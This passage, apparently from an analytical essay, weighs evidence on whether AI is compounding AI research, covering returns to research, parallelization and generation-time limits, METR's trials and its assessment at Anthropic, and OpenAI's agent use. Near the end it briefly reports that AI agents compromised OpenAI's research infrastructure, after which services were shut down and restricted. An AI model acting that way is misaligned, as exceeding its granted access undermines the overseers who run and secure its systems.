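Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a test model, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Researchers can also learn from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Automated researchers could catch bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and study the results more thoroughly than people have time to. Some work, such as improving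 the instructions and software around a model, needs few large experiments.

Whether these replies work depends mostly on what researchers need to test. If results from small models reliably predict results in large ones, more efficient training allows more experiments, and r stays close to its full value. But if some discoveries about leading models require experiments at full size, and companies use their efficiency gains to build bigger models, the number of such experiments may not rise at all. Eth and Davidson halve their own range for r to account for this objection.

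Whether a loop can sustain itself also depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. The 60% calculation assumes that more of one can always partly make up for less of the other. If they are poor substitutes, experiments become a bottleneck, and adding AI researchers eventually achieves almost nothing. Tadepalli notes that published estimates of this elasticity range from no substitution to easy substitution, which is too wide a range to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues list training data as another possible bottleneck, although some researchers think that most better algorithms let companies get more out of the data they already have.

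### How many researchers can work at once?

The idea production function allows for crowding through λ, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. He imagines engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers there are, they can't double its output in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it, and test it before doing the same for the next one. A better simulator might let them test several changes at once, but someone has to develop it first.

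Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, therefore adds a ceiling to the model. Research can absorb only a certain amount of effort at once, and beyond that amount, more researchers make no difference. Better ways of dividing, coordinating and combining work raise the ceiling. There are three possibilities:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, it never matters, and r alone decides the outcome.
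- If the ceiling rises more slowly than that, but still faster than steady growth requires, progress explodes later and more slowly.
- If the ceiling rises only fast enough for steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

In Trammell's model, an explosion also doesn't happen if r is below 1. But r above 1 doesn't guarantee one, so even a precise estimate of r would no longer be enough to predict an explosion.

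AI researchers could be far easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know, without years of education, and share their code and notes directly. They are also less likely to leave and start a rival company. Trammell expects these advantages to raise the ceiling a great deal when AI takes over from people, but only once. To sustain the loop after that, the ceiling would have to keep rising with the number of researchers. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of them may explore fewer ideas than a smaller, more varied group. Companies could probably train them to think differently, though.

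The historical record doesn't show how fast the ceiling can rise, because the number of human researchers never grew quickly enough to reach it. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. His argument weakens forecasts of when the explosion will happen more than it weakens the case that it will, because almost all of those forecasts assume there is no ceiling.

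### Generation time

The equations so far assume that every improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In reality, a company first has to build the improvement into a new system, train that system and put it to work. The time each pass round this loop takes is called the generation time. Ord proves that software can't improve without limit by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

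If no pass can take less than a week, at most 52 passes fit into a year. Each raises the software's ability by a finite amount, so its ability is still finite at the end of the year and at any later date. This holds however large the finite gains are. If every pass squared the software's ability, a score of 2 would become 65,536 after four passes and more than four billion after five, but it would still be finite after any number of passes.

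Reaching infinity by a fixed date therefore requires the generation time to shrink fast enough that infinitely many passes fit into a limited time. If the passes take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they all fit into two years. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, and infinity is not reached by any fixed date. When infinitely many passes do fit, each one can add very little, as long as the sum of the gains has no upper limit.

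The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a loop of the first kind in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of speeding them up. The first doubling takes two years, but the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. The example ignores the rising difficulty of further improvements and the time a factory needs to make a new chip.

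Factories and training runs are where the generation time stops shrinking. In Eth and Davidson's eight-month explosion, the twentieth doubling would take about six hours, while training a leading model takes about three months. They reply that companies can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut the training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. Repeated gains would keep shortening the loop, and some improvements don't need a full training run.

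Ord doubts that this can continue indefinitely, and he thinks each loop has some minimum time. The shortest loops take seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the program that surrounds it, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly unless the model gets better too. Loops that go through training take months, and replacing the machines that print chips can take decades.

Burtsev derives a related limit from a model with a delay. However fast the research goes, a small initial gain can't grow by more than a factor of R per development cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. Shorter cycles would raise that yearly limit, but extra research effort would not.

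Growth can still accelerate even if it can't become vertical. On a path Ord considers plausible, software first improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth settles at a new, much higher exponential rate, and it finally slows as the software nears a limit. Automation thus raises the growth rate by a large but fixed amount. If it made progress ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate.

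How far the fast phase could go is very uncertain. The table's trillion-fold room for software improvement is the product of two guesses. The first AI to match top human experts might need about 100,000 times as much compute to learn as a person does, and software might then become about ten million times more efficient than the human brain. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to lie just above human ability, since people were only the first species clever enough to do science. Near the limit, r has to fall towards zero, because even unlimited research can't improve software that is already as good as it can be. In Burtsev's model, R also rises above 1 for a time and then drops back below it as one approach to AI runs out of improvements, unless a new approach makes more improvements possible.

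## Is AI research compounding already, and how could one tell?

Part of the loop is already running, since Claude writes much of the code that researchers at Anthropic use to build its successors. Several groups have measured how much AI speeds up AI research, and most of their recent figures suggest a real gain. But a one-off gain, an amplifying loop and a compounding loop can all begin with the same rise in pace. They differ in how the pace changes afterwards and in how it would change if a laboratory removed one of the inputs.

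### What each outcome would look like

- A one-off gain gives a jump in ability, or a faster rate for a while, and then progress returns to its old rate.
- An amplifying loop (r below 1) gives a higher steady rate, which lasts only while compute and staff keep growing.
- A compounding loop (r of 1 or more) gives a rate that holds or rises even when compute and staff stay constant.

Suppose a laboratory uses the same version of its AI for two years while its staff and compute grow as before. The AI is then an ordinary tool, like a gene sequencer, and the extra pace it gives fades as problems get harder. If the AI only ever gave a one-off gain, that pace would have faded anyway, and stopping the upgrades makes no difference. If a loop was sustaining the pace, with AI speeding up the research that improves AI, the laboratory falls behind an otherwise identical one that keeps upgrading. The gap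 between the two is the most the loop can have contributed, since some upgrades come from training on more chips rather than from better research.

To distinguish a compounding loop from an amplifying one, a laboratory could keep upgrading its AI while holding compute and staff constant. Only a compounding loop would keep up its pace. Freezing the AI can't distinguish them, because the pace falls back in both.

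No laboratory is known to have run either experiment. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates a version of the compute freeze. The simulation has one parameter for the initial speed-up, when AI first takes over the research, and another, r, for the returns to research. Most measurements of AI's effect on AI research provide evidence about the initial speed-up but little about the returns.

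People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Some use it for any feedback from better AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for research without people (METR, 2026). On the loosest definition, it is already happening. METR's economists ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". They list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but say they can't rule out a long and rapid one.

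### Does AI speed up the people who use it?

In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and that the new recruits took 4% less. Neither result rules out zero effect, because the interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

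METR considers these results unreliable because people who expected AI to help most kept themselves or their work out of the trial. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task took. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial found.

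At face value, developers using AI went from working at 0.84 times their normal speed to 1.22 times, a rise of about 45% within a year. The comparison is rough because only some of the original developers came back. Even a better trial wouldn't reveal a feedback loop, because these developers didn't build the AI they used, and each new version came from other people's work.

Surveys give larger figures. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI but estimated that it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2025 estimate is hard to reconcile with the first trial, in which AI slowed developers down while they believed it sped them up. The trial involved different people, but the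 survey respondents probably overestimate how much AI helped them in 2025.

### What eight times as much code implies

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

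Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure implies for research as a whole. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers divide their time to get the most done. If the elasticity of substitution σ between coding and other work is 1, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

σ makes almost no difference here, although it made an enormous difference in the earlier example of the researcher whose coding became instant, because Kwa starts from how much code people produced and not from how fast AI lets them produce it. If σ is 0.5, researchers move most of their time to other work once coding is quick, so they must have become 23 times as fast at coding to produce eight times as much code. Their total output is then 2.75 times what it was. If σ is 2, they spend 83% of their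 time coding and need to be only 4.8 times as fast, and total output rises to 2.91 times what it was. The eightfold increase in code also rules out a strict bottleneck, because code output could only have doubled if code and other work had to stay in fixed proportions.

Kwa mainly worries that the extra code is worth less than the old code. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who had tasks both with and without access to AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If AI makes code 1.83 times as long for the same purpose, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. With that figure, a version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times. Researchers may also write code they barely need, or write more code because coding has become fun. Kwa's final estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times, and he says others at METR disagree with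 his assumptions and conclusion.

Research also needs compute, so making researchers more productive speeds up progress by a smaller proportion. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays fixed, making researchers 2.83 times as productive makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would require making them about 3.5 times as productive.

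The quarterly figures are closer to a test of how productivity changes over time. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, then 5.8 times, then 8 times. By the square-root rule, researchers' output was 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8 times the old level. The second increase was smaller, which could mean that a one-off gain is running out. It could also reflect incomplete data, because the last figure may cover only the first half of the quarter. Kwa calculates that code per person could have passed 10 times the old level by the end of that quarter.

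### AI at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows how quickly the company's researchers adopted AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher by use consumed more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

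These figures measure the effort going into research. An agent's working day isn't equivalent to a researcher's, so 3.1 agent-days don't quadruple the research staff. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal, which alone would allow more experiments. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

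More than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents produced. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* also describes planning as the rare exception to a rise in agent use across the stages of research.

### Has progress itself sped up?

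If AI makes research faster, AI systems should improve faster too. Epoch AI looked for this speed-up in data from 2023 onwards, using four measures, including METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one score. Progress had sped up on three of the four.

Epoch AI's best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the older ones. Other accelerating curves fitted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate.

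The jump looks like a one-off gain. The steeper trend could be a feedback loop, but it could also be a temporary rise unrelated to AI doing research. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, puts growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been moving compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once that method takes up a sizeable share of spending, the share can't keep rising as fast. Similarly, a rising share of people in research kept US growth above its long-run rate for decades.

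Measurement error makes short runs of data hard to interpret. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, twice the previous leader's, but with a range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, rose above the company's earlier trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* offers three explanations that don't require a feedback loop: a single result might be a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or it might have increased its training compute by an unusual amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large, and Anthropic can't increase model size that much with every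 release. After interviewing the people responsible, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos #3* on thezvi.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It had seen test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents, and had interviewed about 15 key employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings at length on thezvi:

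- Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on its own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one.
- Allowing for all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.
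- METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up.
- AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.
- METR saw no shortage of data, compute or algorithmic ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times, so it wasn't confident about this.

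Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI's share is "perhaps ≈80%". If that means 80% of the extra pace, then AI added about 0.7 of the old pace and everything else added about 0.2. Kwa's calculation for the second quarter implies that AI added 0.77 of the old pace. It is encouraging that the two estimates are close, since Kwa started from code output and METR mostly from other evidence, but both are too uncertain for the agreement to prove much.

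The timing supports METR's guess. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that covers AI risk, notes that the speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but in METR's view they can't explain why it lasted. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, also rose from almost none early in the year to about a quarter by August, by the company's own count.

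Staff opinion is much weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave these informal polls very little weight, because staff answered with little thought and one person's speed-up isn't the same as the company's. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

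The largest weakness is that outsiders can't check the central judgement. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it's hard to tell by how much. According to KSL, METR takes no payment for its work, though companies give it access to their models.

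Toby Ord argues from the public test scores that progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, after allowing for the one-off jump that usually comes with a much larger training run like the one for Mythos. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic left out. METR also repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, other tests and some models left out, and nearly every version gave about twice the old pace. None of this fully answers Ord, because repeating the analysis helps only if some versions allow for a jump.

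Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

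The most important detail for the question of compounding is METR's finding that training compute had not begun to grow faster. It was still growing, however, so Anthropic's speed-up didn't happen under anything like a compute freeze. Running AI agents for a whole company also takes compute. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive, which suggests that extra spending explains part of the acceleration. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes sceptics who noted that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

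### Naam against the AI Futures Project

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), estimates that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI makes researchers more productive and expects rapid progress. But he thinks AI research has diminishing returns, so each gain in ability speeds up research less than the last, and further progress takes more compute and money.

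If Naam's "strength" is the same quantity as r, his estimate puts r between 0.1 and 0.2. A loop that weak raises the long-run pace by only 11% to 25%. METR's doubling would then have to come mostly from one-off gains or from inputs outside the loop, and most of it would fade.

His best evidence is that AI researchers can leave little of their work to AI. At OpenAI, models working without help completed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes only 86% of the time. In the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they could do unaided 80% of the time were about 15 minutes long, and July was no better than the average.

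In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* added newer data and gave about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Estimates from test scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly since June than forecasters predicted.

Part of that gap arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam notes that a specialist can be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would leave a gap of about three or four times. Researchers may also give AI harder and vaguer work as it improves, which could keep the figure flat. OpenAI did find that its researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks.

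Evidence on task length also doesn't directly measure how much AI speeds up research. A model that can't finish an hour's work alone can still make a researcher much faster, and METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic mainly as an assistant. METR had already argued, when it criticized Anthropic's earlier risk report, that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Models' inability to finish long tasks alone is stronger evidence against forecasts that AI will soon do research by itself.

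The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, updated its forecast in November 2026 in response to METR's report on Anthropic. It now thinks AI that can fully automate AI research will more likely than not arrive in 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* on thezvi. The original scenario had the pace of research doubling in early 2027, so 80,000 Hours notes that events may be a few months ahead of it if METR is right.

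The case for this forecast depends on AI soon taking over more of the work, so that the pace of research keeps rising well beyond double. Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead research there by mid-2027, with research plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% in 2026, and now says he was seriously wrong.

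But this case rests on a trend of about one year at one company, and most of the evidence for what caused it isn't public. The extrapolation also assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the first. Even some people who expect very fast progress think the update goes too far. Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below half, and worries that people are treating superintelligence that year as the default.

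The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models failed at four-digit sums in 2023 and solved one of the field's most famous problems in 2026. Naam also expects superhuman AI in mathematics, but says other fields may differ because a computer can check a proof at once and generate endless practice problems, while many research decisions take time and judgement to assess. I think Naam is right that nobody has yet shown a loop strong enough to sustain itself, but his evidence is too indirect to support a figure as precise as five to ten times.

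### Why one doubling fits all three outcomes

Suppose that research staff and compute together grow 2.4-fold a year, the rate at which leading laboratories have added staff, and that the pace of software progress was steady until October 2025. The table follows three imaginary laboratories from then on, using the growth equations from earlier sections with λ at 1:

- In the laboratory with a one-off gain, a new tool doubles what researchers get done, and then never improves.
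- In the laboratory with an amplifying loop, the same tool arrives, and a loop with an r of 0.5 keeps improving it.
- In the laboratory with a compounding loop, AI takes over all the research at the old pace, with an r of 1.2.

All figures are multiples of the old pace.

| Laboratory | Average pace, October 2025 to October 2026 | Pace in October 2026 | Pace a year later if the AI stays frozen | Pace a year later if compute and staff stay constant |
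|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off gain | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Amplifying loop | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Compounding loop | 1.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

METR's estimate for the year was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. All three averages fall within it, though the average for the one-off gain, most of which has faded by the end of the year, is barely inside the lower end. By October 2026 the laboratories differ much more, at 1.3, 2.0 and 3.3 times the old pace, but METR's range for the current pace was roughly 1.3 to 3, nearly as wide as the spread between the laboratories.

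The table is illustrative and is not fitted to Anthropic's data. METR's index reflects compute as well as software, and Claude has not taken over all of the company's research. The equations also leave out the time to train each new model and any limit on how many researchers can work at once, so the compounding figures are too high. A more realistic compounding loop would look even more like the others at first.

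Real tools also keep improving, which makes the outcomes harder to tell apart. If Anthropic replaced its frozen tool with a better one every few months, one-off gains could hold the pace near 2 as long as the replacements continued. Whether that counts as a loop depends on where each better model came from. Researchers working with Claude may have found the improvements, or Anthropic may have trained the model on more chips, and the pace would be the same in both cases.

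OpenAI came closest to a compute freeze, though by accident. On 20 July 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used for training and then restored it with strict limits. On 7 August it added restrictions on research with its newest class of model, Astra. Over the following week, the number of chips researchers used for Astra experiments fell by 59%, but they moved about 85% of that compute to other models, so total compute in the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed. OpenAI's figures also don't measure how fast the research advanced.
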